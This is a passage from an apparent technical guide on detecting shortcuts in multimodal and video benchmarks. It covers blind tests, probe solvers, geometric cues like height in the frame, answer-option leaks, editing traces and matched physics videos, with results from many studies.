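Even the corrected results are concerning, because a newer model still scored far above chance without the images, although MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

The correction is not enough when one answer is much more common than the others, because a solver can then beat random guessing without reading anything. The designer should therefore also report the score for always giving the most common answer.

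### Training a probe solver on the test set's text

A model may do badly on a blind test only because it hasn't seen enough of the benchmark to learn its patterns. The Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) from Brown and colleagues addresses this by training a probe solver on the test set itself. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test set at random into k equal parts, called folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
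2. Train the probe on the text and correct answers of four folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the unseen one, starting with a fresh probe each time.
5. Calculate the overall accuracy, and give every item a bias score, s(x), equal to the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer when the item was unseen.

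Testing a probe on an unseen fold prevents it from scoring well by memorising the answers. A high score then means that the other questions contain patterns that help to answer the unseen ones.

Brown and colleagues built two kinds of probe. One is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they tuned with a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This took about 20 minutes on four graphics processors for a benchmark of around 3,000 questions, and it needs no prior idea of what the patterns might be. The results for four benchmarks were:

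| Benchmark | Blind, before tuning | Blind, after tuning | Gain in points | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench (images) | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 | 43.1% |
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor spaces) | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 | 34.0% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 | Not given |
| VideoMME (general videos) | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 | Not given |

An ordinary blind test would have made VSI-Bench look safe, since the untuned model did worse than always giving the most common answer. The probe could have gained 9 points from tuning just by learning which answers are common, but the other 22.4 points must come from more specific patterns. The gains are smaller on MMMU and VideoMME, where people or language models wrote the questions individually instead of filling in templates.

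The other probe is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses hand-chosen features, such as the object named in the question, the average answer for that object, and how often each option has been correct. The probe has to calculate these statistics from the training folds only, or the features would leak the answers. The forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly more than the language model, but only 43.5% on VSI-Bench. It runs in seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor, but it is hard to use when the questions follow no template.

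The forest's main advantage is that it shows which features its predictions depend on. On VSI-Bench questions about an object's longest dimension, the forest scored 61.4%, and the average size for that kind of object accounted for 0.968 of the total feature importance. The items with the highest bias scores involved objects that hardly vary in size, such as dishwashers, which averaged 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Bias scores were much lower for ceiling lights, which averaged 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

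Brown and colleagues found other patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have an answer of 3 or less, so a solver that always answers "2" does well. In the benchmark's questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, "clock" comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include it. In CV-Bench's depth questions, "keyboard" and "clothes" are correct every time they are an option. Once designers know about such patterns, they can use the bias scores to choose which items to remove, as Brown and colleagues did to make VSI-Bench-Debiased.

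TsT gives a model the answers to four-fifths of the test, which no real test-taker sees, but training on new questions from the same templates can have a similar effect. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions for VSI-Bench, using different scenes, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them with the videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% when it was tested with the videos, and almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%, when it was tested without them. The first result alone could be mistaken for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

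A low TsT score may only mean that the probe had too few questions to learn from. The chest X-ray model from Asadi and colleagues had only 3 billion parameters, but it trained on 100,000 questions. A test set of 3,000 questions may be too small for a probe to find subtle patterns, so a designer who also has training questions should try training the probe on them.

### Where blind answers come from

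A solver can answer questions without the image for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) distinguish answer leakage, where the wording or options make only one answer plausible, from world knowledge, where the model already knows the fact. They gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The MMMU figure is higher than the tuned probe's 43.5%, which shows how much a blind result depends on the strength of the solver. Using cut-offs of 80% accuracy for yes/no questions and 50% for others, they classed 40.7% of the questions as too easy to answer without the image. These figures combine leakage and knowledge, so separating the two takes further tests.

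| Source of the answer | Example | A test that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | Only a horse could plausibly wear the blanket | Replace the wrong options with ones that fit the wording equally well |
| World knowledge | The capital of Wyoming, asked beside a map of the state | Compare smaller and larger language models without the image |
| Option elimination | Ruling out a negative length in a geometry question | Remove the options and ask for a written answer |
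| Contamination | A public exam question that was in the training data with its answer | Compare with new questions of the same kind |
| Patterns in the test set | "Clothes" is correct whenever it is an option | Run TsT |

Brown and colleagues report results for the second of these tests. On MMMU, a larger language model improved the blind score substantially, while adding the images helped very little. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model made almost no difference to the blind score. Together with the TsT results, this suggests that blind success comes largely from knowledge on MMMU and from patterns in the benchmark itself on VSI-Bench. Adding more obscure objects to VSI-Bench would therefore do little to lower blind scores if their sizes were just as predictable.

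*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown, using a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese questions, mostly from school exams and driving tests. Five leading models averaged 72.7% when they received the question as text and the diagram or chart as an image. Without the images, they averaged 51.5%, compared with 25.9% for random guessing, so they kept about 55% of their advantage over guessing. A language model and human checkers judged that only 185 of the questions (7.3%) could be answered from the text alone, so inspecting the questions would not have revealed how well the models could do without the images.

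Dang and colleagues then sorted two models' blind responses by the method each response appeared to use. Gemini-3-Pro eliminated options or applied subject knowledge in 77.8% of its responses, and 67.7% of those were correct. For Sonnet-4.0, the figures were 63.1% and 52.3%. Because elimination and subject knowledge share a category, the results don't show how much each contributed. The sorting also relies on what the models wrote, which may differ from how they reached their answers.

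Contamination seems to have played a small part. Gemini-3-Pro's output included claims to remember 253 of the questions, but the model got only 54.2% of these right, and Dang and colleagues could match just 56 to the original exams. Removing those 56 changed the five models' average score on the full benchmark by 0.06 percentage points. However, this check would miss any answer that a model learned in training and gave without such a claim.

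Dang and colleagues regard the remaining blind accuracy as normal exam technique rather than a flaw in the benchmark. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to predict exam results. But if a designer wants a high score to show skill at reading charts and diagrams, eliminating options is a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition, even though students do it too.

Blind tests can also help show whether a model ignored an image it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) says the output alone cannot settle this, so it compares the model's responses to the same question with and without the image. Dang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that 42% of the models' errors with the image repeated the answer given without it. They take this to mean that the models often stuck to an earlier assumption and disregarded the image. Some of these matches will be coincidences, however.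 If a model answers a four-option question wrongly both times and picks among the three wrong options at random, its errors will match a third of the time. Errors may also match because one wrong option is tempting with or without the image. The overall rate of 42% is not far above a third, and the rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 33.5%, is almost equal to it.

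## Checking for simple cues and formulas inside the image

A benchmark can pass every blind test and still be easy to solve from one simple property of the image. To check for such shortcuts, a designer writes probe solvers that receive only one cue, such as the positions of two boxes, and counts how many answers they get right.

### Distance from height in the frame

Suppose a level camera with a focal length of f pixels stands at height h above a flat floor. Counting rows down from the top of the image, the horizon is at row v₀ and a point on the floor at depth Z appears at row v. The line from the camera to that point drops by h over the distance Z. In the image, the same line drops by v − v₀ pixels over the focal length f. These drops and distances form similar triangles, so (v − v₀)/f = h/Z, and therefore Z = fh/(v − v₀).

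With f = 800, h = 1.5 m and v₀ = 240, fh is 1,200. A chair that touches the floor at row 480 is 1,200/(480 − 240) = 5 m away, and one that touches it at row 360 is 1,200/(360 − 240) = 10 m away.

A solver can order the chairs by distance without knowing f, h or v₀, because Z always gets smaller as v gets larger, so the chair with the lower contact point is closer. This rule works across photographs from different cameras, as long as the camera is not tilted sideways. If the camera is fixed, a solver can also find fh and v₀ from two items with known distances, then use the formula to calculate other distances. For the two chairs, 5(480 − v₀) = 10(360 − v₀), so v₀ = 240 and fh = 1,200.

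The rule and the formula both fail for objects that don't stand on the floor. If the bottom of a wall lamp is 1.2 m above the floor, it is 0.3 m below the camera. From 2 m away, it appears at row 240 + 800 × 0.3/2 = 360, level with the chair that is 10 m away. The formula would therefore give the lamp's distance as 10 m, and under "lower is closer" the chair at 5 m would wrongly count as closer than the lamp at 2 m.

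Neural networks can learn to depend on an object's vertical position in the image to estimate its distance. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from one photograph. It was trained on KITTI, a dataset filmed from a car with a fixed camera. They cut cars out of some photographs and pasted them into others, changing position and size separately. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network's estimate of its distance rose roughly as it should. When they shrank the car without moving its base, the estimate did not change.

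They also cropped the photographs at different heights to imitate a camera pointing up or down. The horizon in the network's depth maps moved by only about 71% of the true shift, so its estimates of the distance to obstacles were wrong. Estimating distance from height in the frame is reasonable on flat roads with a fixed camera. It becomes a shortcut if someone takes a good KITTI score as evidence that the network can judge distance on hills or from a different vehicle.

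### One rule on CV-Bench-3D

In *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on CV-Bench-3D, the depth and distance questions of CV-Bench. Patterns in the text already give away many answers in that benchmark, but this test used only the boxes around the objects. For each of the 600 depth questions, they chose the object whose box reached lower in the image. This was correct 85.3% of the time and wrong on only 88 questions.

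Min and colleagues audited the same questions by comparing the centres of the boxes. They excluded 172 questions in which the centres differed in height by less than 5% of the image. Of the other 428 questions, 84.8% (363) agreed with the rule. The two results are very close, but the bottom of the box is better for a probe because it is usually nearer to the point where the object touches the floor.

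Some of this skew comes from ordinary photographs. Zou and Marttinen measured the same cue in SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with sensor depth readings. Among pairs of objects at clearly different heights in the frame, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time. Apparent size was a weaker cue, since the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs that clearly differed in size. A designer who samples photographs without checking them will probably build a benchmark that favours the height cue.

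The rule's score is a useful baseline for models. A model that scores 80% on the depth questions does worse than a rule that uses no pixel data, while one that scores 95% must be doing more than applying the rule but may still rely on the cue. In Min and colleagues' audit, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 98.1% where the cue was right and 90.8% where it was wrong, while the much smaller NVILA-Lite-2B scored 74.4% and 40.0%.

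A gap like this could also arise if the questions that contradict the cue happen to be harder. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes a more direct test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that gives each image patch a code for its position. The experiment mirrored the height codes without changing the content of the patches. This changed 51.0% of the depth answers that had followed the height cue but only 17.2% of those that had gone against it, as one would expect if the model used height to judge depth. Mirroring the left-right codes changed 16.3% and 27.6% respectively.

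### 3DCueBench

To make the rule useless, Yang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, 3DCueBench, from ten existing datasets. It has 400 depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, and 400 distance questions, which ask which is closer to a third object. The obvious cue for the distance questions is which object looks closer to the third one in the picture. In one photograph, some books look closer to an armchair than a storage box does, but the box is actually closer.

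For each task, the cues favour the correct answer in half of the questions and a wrong answer in the other half, called cue-conflicting items. Each rule that the researchers balanced therefore scores 50%. They kept only questions on which all the selected rules for the task agreed, which makes the two halves easy to compare, but a wrong answer on a conflicting item does not show which rule misled the model.

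3DCueBench also balances difficulty, measured by the relative gap between the two distances d₁ and d₂, g = |d₁ − d₂|/max(d₁, d₂). For objects at 5 m and 10 m, g is 0.5. Smaller gaps make questions harder, and no question in CV-Bench-3D has a gap below 0.16. 3DCueBench divides gaps from 0.10 to 1 into four ranges, with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting items in each. Otherwise, the conflicting items might have been harder, and a low score on them would have been difficult to interpret.

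The results for two general-purpose models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were:

| Model | Depth, cues right | Depth, cues wrong | Distance, cues right | Distance, cues wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 92.5% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 69.8% | 93.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.5 did very well on the distance questions when the cue was right and worse than guessing when the cue was wrong. Its answers matched the rule 78.8% of the time. Its overall score of 64.6% hides this difference and could be mistaken for a modest ability to judge distance.

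Other systems did much better. GeoUG, a model by Yang, Li and colleagues that can generate a depth map before it answers, got 86.5% of the distance questions right. Depth Anything 3, a depth estimator from 2025, got the same score when a program calculated the distances from its depth maps without a language model. The scoring was stricter than for GPT-5.5, since a question counted as correct only if the system was right with the options in both orders.

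These two scores cover all 400 distance questions. Each system missed 54, so even if every miss was among the 200 conflicting questions, it got 146 of those right, or 73%. Most of the conflicting questions can therefore be answered from the image, and impossible questions can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 35.7%.

GeoUG's training included distance questions chosen because the cues were misleading, so it could have learned to pick the opposite of what the cue suggests. That strategy works on VQA-CP, where the test reverses the patterns in the training data, but it would score only 50% on 3DCueBench.

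An image-level cue can also reach a model that has no image. 3DCueBench gives the coordinates of each object in the question, so a text-only model can compare them. Without the images, two models chose the object with the closer coordinates on 99.6% and 100% of the distance questions, but their accuracy was only about 50% because the benchmark is balanced. In an unbalanced benchmark, the same behaviour would have produced a high blind score, and removing patterns in the wording would not have lowered it.

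### Cues for size and contact

A flat picture can also suggest spatial relations other than depth order. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses rendered scenes of simple solids and balances a cue for each of five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and fitting through the gap between two other objects. In one scene, a cube looks too big for the gap because it is nearer to the camera. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap is only 60. In the scene's 3D space, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit.

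Dan measured the shortcut gap, which is how much more accurate a model is on items where the cue helps than on items where it misleads. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 had gaps of 18 to 37 percentage points. On medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, the models answered 99–100% of the questions correctly, so they could apply the relations once they had the layout.

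Other factors explain part of the gap. In every "touching" item with a misleading cue, one object hides part of another. When the two objects do touch, the point of contact is hidden, which would make the question hard for any solver. Many of the misleading "between" items are close to the boundary between true and false. Without these two relations, the gaps fall to between 7 and 29 points. The evidence is strongest for the fitting questions. After Dan adjusted for difficulty, the gaps on these questions were still 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini on the medium scenes. More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.5 still got only 57% of the misleading fitting items right at high effort, up from 33%.

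*CueClash* also shows that balancing a simple cue may leave a formula that works. An object w pixels wide at depth Z has a real width of wZ/f. Substituting the floor formula for Z gives wh/(v − v₀), so a solver can compare two real widths by comparing their values of w/(v − v₀), without knowing the focal length or the camera height. Dan wrote a probe solver that does this for the fitting questions. Its accuracy on the medium scenes was:

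| | Object fits | Object does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel widths suggest the right answer | 97% | 100% |
| Pixel widths suggest the wrong answer | 3% | 93% |

The four groups are the same size, so the formula scores about 73% overall, compared with 50% for the pixel widths alone. It fails when the gap runs away from the camera, because the gap then looks much narrower than it is and the formula does not correct for this. Adjusting size for distance is arguably part of the ability being tested, so a designer might accept the formula as partly legitimate. The designer should still report its score, since a model that scores 73% on these questions may understand nothing about the layout beyond that adjustment.

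### When the answer options reveal the answer

Some visual tests use pictures as answer options, and these can contain a cue to the correct answer. RAVEN, a 2019 puzzle dataset, shows a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The shapes in the panels follow rules, such as getting larger along each row, and the solver has to choose the missing panel from eight options. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hu and colleagues had found a flaw in how the dataset's generator made the wrong options, which let a solver identify the correct answer perfectly from the eight options alone.

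This kind of leak can happen when the generator makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is a large black square, and of the seven wrong options, two differ from it in size, three in colour and two in shape. Six of the eight options are then large, five are black and six are square, so a solver can find the correct answer by choosing the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the puzzle.

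Hu and colleagues created a revised dataset, Balanced-RAVEN, which removes the shortcut by generating the options differently. In the simple example, one fix would be to use every combination of two sizes, two colours and two shapes. Each value would then appear in four of the eight options, so counting values would not help identify the answer.

Wu and colleagues compared their own model, called SCL, with CoPINet, the previous leader on RAVEN. They tested both models on RAVEN with the eight panels of the puzzle visible and hidden, and then on Balanced-RAVEN:

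| Model | RAVEN | RAVEN, puzzle hidden | Balanced-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 95.0% | 46.3% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 12.2% | 95.0% |

CoPINet and SCL scored about equally well on the original dataset, and both beat the human score of 84.4%. When the puzzle was hidden, CoPINet's score rose slightly, while SCL's fell to about 12.5%, the score expected from guessing. SCL puts each option into its own copy of the puzzle and scores the copies separately, so it has little opportunity to use the differences between options.

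CoPINet's 95.0% accuracy with the puzzle hidden is stronger evidence of a shortcut than its drop on Balanced-RAVEN. New answer options can make a puzzle harder even for a model that reasons as intended, which could explain a drop but not a high score without the puzzle. For example, another model, LEN, fell from 72.9% to 39.0%, and some or all of that drop could have come from harder options.

### Traces of editing

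Designers often create test items by editing existing images, and the edit can reveal the label. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for this problem in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question. In one of them, TUBench, the designers made half of the 400 questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A solver can therefore look for a blank cell and ignore the question.

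He and Chen detected this with an image-only probe. They passed each image, without the question, through a vision-language model with fixed weights and took the model's internal state at the end of the input. They trained a small network to predict from this state whether the question was answerable. They tested the network with five-fold cross-validation, as in the Test-set Stress-Test, and kept questions about the same image in the same fold.

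The probe answered 99.67% of the table questions correctly. It scored 60.88% across all of TUBench because it did no better than guessing on the geometry and photograph questions. A designer who looked only at the overall score might have missed how serious the problem with the tables was.

Combining images from different sources can leave a similar cue. One part of another benchmark, MM-UPD, creates unanswerable items by pairing questions with unrelated images. The image-only probe scored 74.71% on that part, which He and Chen attribute to differences between the image collections.

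An image-only probe can score high even without detecting traces of editing, because if each image has only one question, the image's ordinary content may predict the label. For the tables, a designer could test whether a model relies on blank cells by blanking one that the question doesn't need. A model that reads the table should still answer, but one that looks for blank cells will wrongly decline.

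He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. The image-only probe scored 47.56% on it and a question-only probe scored 48.22%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the test set has 300 questions and each probe could train on only about 240 at a time. He and Chen had also used the same underlying model to remove questions whose wording revealed the label, so a question-only probe built on a different model might detect patterns that theirs missed.

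### Writing a probe solver

A designer can build these checks in the following order:

1. List the cues. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, vary six basic properties of an object: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. For a question about two objects, ask which is lower, larger or brighter. For a question about three, add the distances between them in the picture. If the options are pictures, add how much each one resembles the others.
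2. Measure each cue from data that the benchmark already has, such as boxes, outlines or the generator's records. Choose the measurement that fits the geometry, such as the bottom of a box for an object on the floor.
3. Turn each cue into a rule that gives an answer to every item, including ties. Report its accuracy for each type of question and each source of images, as well as overall.
4. If the images come from a generator, write the formula that recovers its parameters. Estimate any unknown constants from a few items, then test the formula on the rest.
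5. Train a small model, such as a set of decision trees, on all the measurements together, in case several weak cues add up to a strong one. Keep images of the same scene in the same fold. When Yang, Li and colleagues separated their data by image instead of by scene, their probe's accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points.
6. Train an image-only probe to look for traces that nobody listed. If the options are pictures, train another on the options alone.
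7. Split the results of each tested model into items that the probe gets right and items that it gets wrong, and compare items of similar difficulty.

Hand-written probes can find only the cues that someone thought of. For the "closer" questions in *CueClash*, Dan balanced the number of pixels each object covers, so a probe based on area scores 50%, but a probe that chooses the lower object gets all 480 of them right. Dan knew this and treated the relation as a control, but a designer who had thought only of area would have concluded that the questions were safe.

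Trained probes search more widely, but they can miss a cue if they have too few examples or if their input features don't capture it. The decision trees that Yang, Li and colleagues trained on the numbers in 3DCueBench's questions scored 56.1% on depth and 53.5% on distance. They note that other shortcuts could score higher.

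## Testing physical reasoning from video

A video can show properties that a photograph can't, such as how slippery a floor is or which of two objects is heavier. But a solver can answer many questions about these properties without following the physics in the video. It may rely on how such objects usually behave, or on a cue in a single frame, such as a ball already lying beside its target. It may also use analytic inversion, applying a formula to a few measurements.

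*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, recommends testing models with only the text, with a single frame, and with the frames in shuffled order. Text-only tests can expose reliance on remembered physics, and single-frame tests can expose reliance on static cues. None of these tests will expose a solver that uses a formula, because it needs the real video, usually in the right order.

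Designers can also test whether models can tell what happened in a video, when and where. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) do this with 1,560 clips in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*. They point out that a model can answer a question about pouring or a collision from patterns in the text but fail to locate the event.

### A bouncing ball

Suppose a ball falls from 1.00 m and rebounds to 0.64 m, and the question asks for its coefficient of restitution, a measure of bounciness. This is the square root of the rebound height divided by the drop height, √(0.64/1.00) = 0.8, so the solver needs only the two peak heights and doesn't have to see the ball touch the floor. The same formula would work on the Moon. The solver can also predict the next peak, 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 m, if the ball lands on the same floor.

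Suppose instead that the ball runs head-on into a second ball of the same mass, which is at rest and free to move, and the restitution is again 0.8. The restitution gives the speed at which the balls separate, but predicting each ball's velocity also requires conservation of momentum. The first ball keeps moving forward at 0.1 times its original speed, while the second moves off at 0.9 times that speed. A solver that only applies the rule that the ball bounces back at 0.8 times its incoming speed would get both the speed and the direction wrong. The correct prediction depends on the two masses, which cannot be inferred from the peak heights.

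Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, built a solver for bouncing balls that tracks the ball's height and passes the height curve to a small neural network. Its estimates had a correlation with the true restitution of 0.98–0.99 on simulated videos and 0.87 on real ones. Three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of only −0.05 to 0.19 on the simulated videos and 0.16 to 0.30 on the real ones. For the real videos, Zhan and colleagues calculated the correct answers from a ratio of the ball's heights, so validation on these videos can't distinguish a solver that only applies this formula from one that captures more of the physics.

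The same study found signs that models recall the physical properties of familiar liquids instead of inferring them from the video. When GPT-4o judged which of two real liquids was thicker, it scored 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On simulated liquids it scored 0.63 and 0.59. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the models tend to use cues such as the type of liquid instead of its motion, so a model might recognise maple syrup and judge it thick without tracking how it spreads.

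### Do numerical estimates follow the video?

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models take quantities such as speed from the video or from memory. The benchmark has 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question gives one fact about the scene, such as an object's size, and asks for another quantity, such as its speed. Scenes in which objects move toward or away from the camera also come with depth information. Suppose a ball is 0.2 m wide and spans 40 pixels, so each pixel represents 0.005 m. If the ball crosses the picture at 300 pixels per second, its speed is 1.5 m/s. The intended solution is to do this calculation, and the shortcut is to guess a typical speed.

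The scoring gives partial credit by checking each estimate against ten error tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, and reporting the share it meets. An estimate 25% too high scores 70%, and an estimate of half the true value scores 40%. People averaged 55.6% and the best model, ChatGPT-5.1, averaged 53.1%. A program that could read exact pixel positions could in principle do far better than either.

On 161 of the questions, Li and colleagues also removed the video. In a separate test, they kept the video but multiplied the given fact by factors between 0.001 and 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor. For example, if the text says that the ball is 2 m wide instead of 0.2 m, the correct speed is 15 m/s.

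| Model | Video and original fact | Original fact only | Video and altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1% | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5% | 44.3% | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1% | 37.2% | 34.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on prior knowledge than on the video. The blind scores support this only in part. The video added 17 points for ChatGPT-5.1, and with such lenient scoring, a blind score of 39% could come from guesses that are typically off by half. The altered facts are better evidence, because a solver that used the formula would have scored just as well with them. But some factors produce absurd scenes, such as a ball 140 m wide, and a model might reasonably treat the number as a mistake. Separate results for mild factors such as 0.2 and 5 would help rule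 this out.

Many of the models also seem unable to apply the formula. When Li and colleagues split the calculation into four steps, from measuring pixels to converting the result, only 3 of 21 models improved. The researchers suggest that errors in the early steps carried through to the final answer. A model that can run measurement software would not have this difficulty, so benchmark designers can't assume that models will remain unable to use the formula.

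### Matched videos

One way to make static cues and remembered behaviour less useful is to show nearly the same events with different correct answers. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made computer-generated scenes in groups of four videos, two physically possible and two impossible. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it:

| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
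|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

A solver that considers only the brick or only the ball's course gets half of the videos right, so it has to combine the two to do better. The benchmark covers four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move continuously, and don't pass through each other. Objects or camera movements hide part of the action, so a solver also has to remember what it saw.

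On the main set of 1,012 videos, where guessing scores 50%, people scored 96.4%. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. The model scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues usually ran each model about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On another 344 videos, whose answers they did not release, they ran each model once with its best settings. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%.

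An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys benchmark but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2. Both benchmarks use the same four-video design, so that design alone does not explain the drop. IntPhys 2 has moving cameras and more realistic scenes, and its objects stay hidden for longer.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of video models without changing the models' weights. A group of four videos counted as correct only if the classifier ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. The best classifier, which used a model called VideoMAE, averaged 73.9%. Punzo and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with published scores because the classifier trained on 151 of the benchmark's scenes and was tested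 on only 51.

Punzo and colleagues also tested what the classifiers needed from the videos. In one run, the VideoMAE classifier scored 76.5% on the normal videos, 52.9% with the frames shuffled, and 17.6% with one frame repeated throughout. It could do little with a single frame, but it often succeeded without the correct order. The V-JEPA 2.1 classifier scored 60.8% with or without shuffling. They suggest that some of this success comes from cues that don't depend on order, rather than from reasoning about how events unfold. Such a cue isn't always a shortcut, though. If some frames show the ball approaching a brick that blocks the whole path and others show it on the far side, something impossible has happened whatever order the frames are in.

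Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) applies matching to a wider range of questions. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as having about 55,000 items, each with two similar videos that share a question but have opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. The best model reported in the paper scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing.

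Punzo and colleagues reached 95.0% on pairs from MVP with a classifier that used V-JEPA, but on a much narrower task. They kept only questions about whether an event was physically plausible, removed the question text, and trained on 2,965 pairs. In one run, the score fell from 95.1% to 72.1% when the frames were shuffled and to 10.6% when a single frame was repeated. The single-frame score is below 25% because matched videos look so alike that the classifier tends to give both the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

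The drop shows that the classifier used information from several frames, but that information could include quirks of the simulators. Punzo and colleagues kept the same events from appearing in both the training and test sets, but both sets contained the same kinds of scene from the same sources. Training without one source and then testing on it would show whether what the classifier learned also applies to sources it hasn't seen.

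### Inferring a property and using it in a new scene

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) requires a solver to infer properties of the specific objects in a video, which judging whether an event is possible does not. In one scenario, a domino falls against another, and the second domino's response reveals something about its mass. A curtain then covers the scene while the simulator rearranges the objects. When it opens, the solver has to predict whether the object marked in red will hit the one marked in yellow. The objects keep their masses, so the solver must use what it inferred before the curtain closed.

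The benchmark covers mass, friction, elasticity and deformability. Some scenarios have no curtain, because the motion that reveals the property continues into the prediction period. Test videos come in pairs that look identical in the first frame of that period but have different outcomes because the hidden property differs. A model therefore can't predict both outcomes correctly from the layout alone. Tung and colleagues also tested models on videos without the opening part that reveals the property, and found that no model reliably used the property to make its predictions.

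*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds a video as a 3D scene, fits physical parameters to the motion, and runs the scene forward. On 384 videos from Physion++, PhysMind scored 59.64% per scene, slightly more than GPT-5.5. It got both videos right in only 27.09% of pairs, a little above the random baseline of 22.92%.

The two scores together also show how often a solver gave different answers to the two videos. The correct answers in a pair always differ, so a solver that gets exactly one video right must have given the same answer to both. The last column below is calculated from Yang and colleagues' scores, assuming every response was a valid yes or no.

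| Solver | Per scene | Per pair | Correct among pairs given different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 59.64% | 27.09% | 52 of 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.07% | 22.40% | 43 of 55 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.56% | 14.59% | 28 of 50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash without video | 49.74% | 2.08% | 4 of 9 |
| Random answers | 48.96% | 22.92% | 44 of 92 |

PhysMind gave the same answer to both videos in 125 of the 192 pairs, so the hidden property usually made no difference to its prediction. When its answers differed, they were the right way round 78% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.5 was also 78%, even though its pair accuracy was slightly below the random baseline. Both systems therefore seem to detect the hidden property in some videos, which is not apparent from pair accuracy alone.

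PhysMind also shows that analytic inversion can be part of a good solution. It uses closed-form equations to fit friction, restitution and mass ratios, then applies collision rules to work out what would happen if the scene changed. Yang and colleagues tested it on CLEVRER, a benchmark of simulated objects colliding on a tabletop. PhysMind correctly answered 70.58% of the questions about removing an object, compared with 51.33% for GPT-5.5. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on questions about what would happen next, scoring 66.96% compared with 85.71%.

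In a smaller test on 100 scenes, PhysMind's language model received the objects' recovered paths but could not run altered versions of the scene. Its accuracy on predictions hardly changed, from 60.00% to 61.43%, but its accuracy on questions about removing an object fell from 71.89% to 16.22%. The recovered paths helped it continue the motion in the video but did not show which new collisions would follow once an object was gone.

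PhysMind can't always recover the parameters it needs to predict a new collision. If two objects never touch, directly or through other objects, their motion does not determine the ratio of their masses. PhysMind then relies on typical values and on parameters from objects that look similar, so part of its prediction comes from prior knowledge.

### Changing the laws of physics

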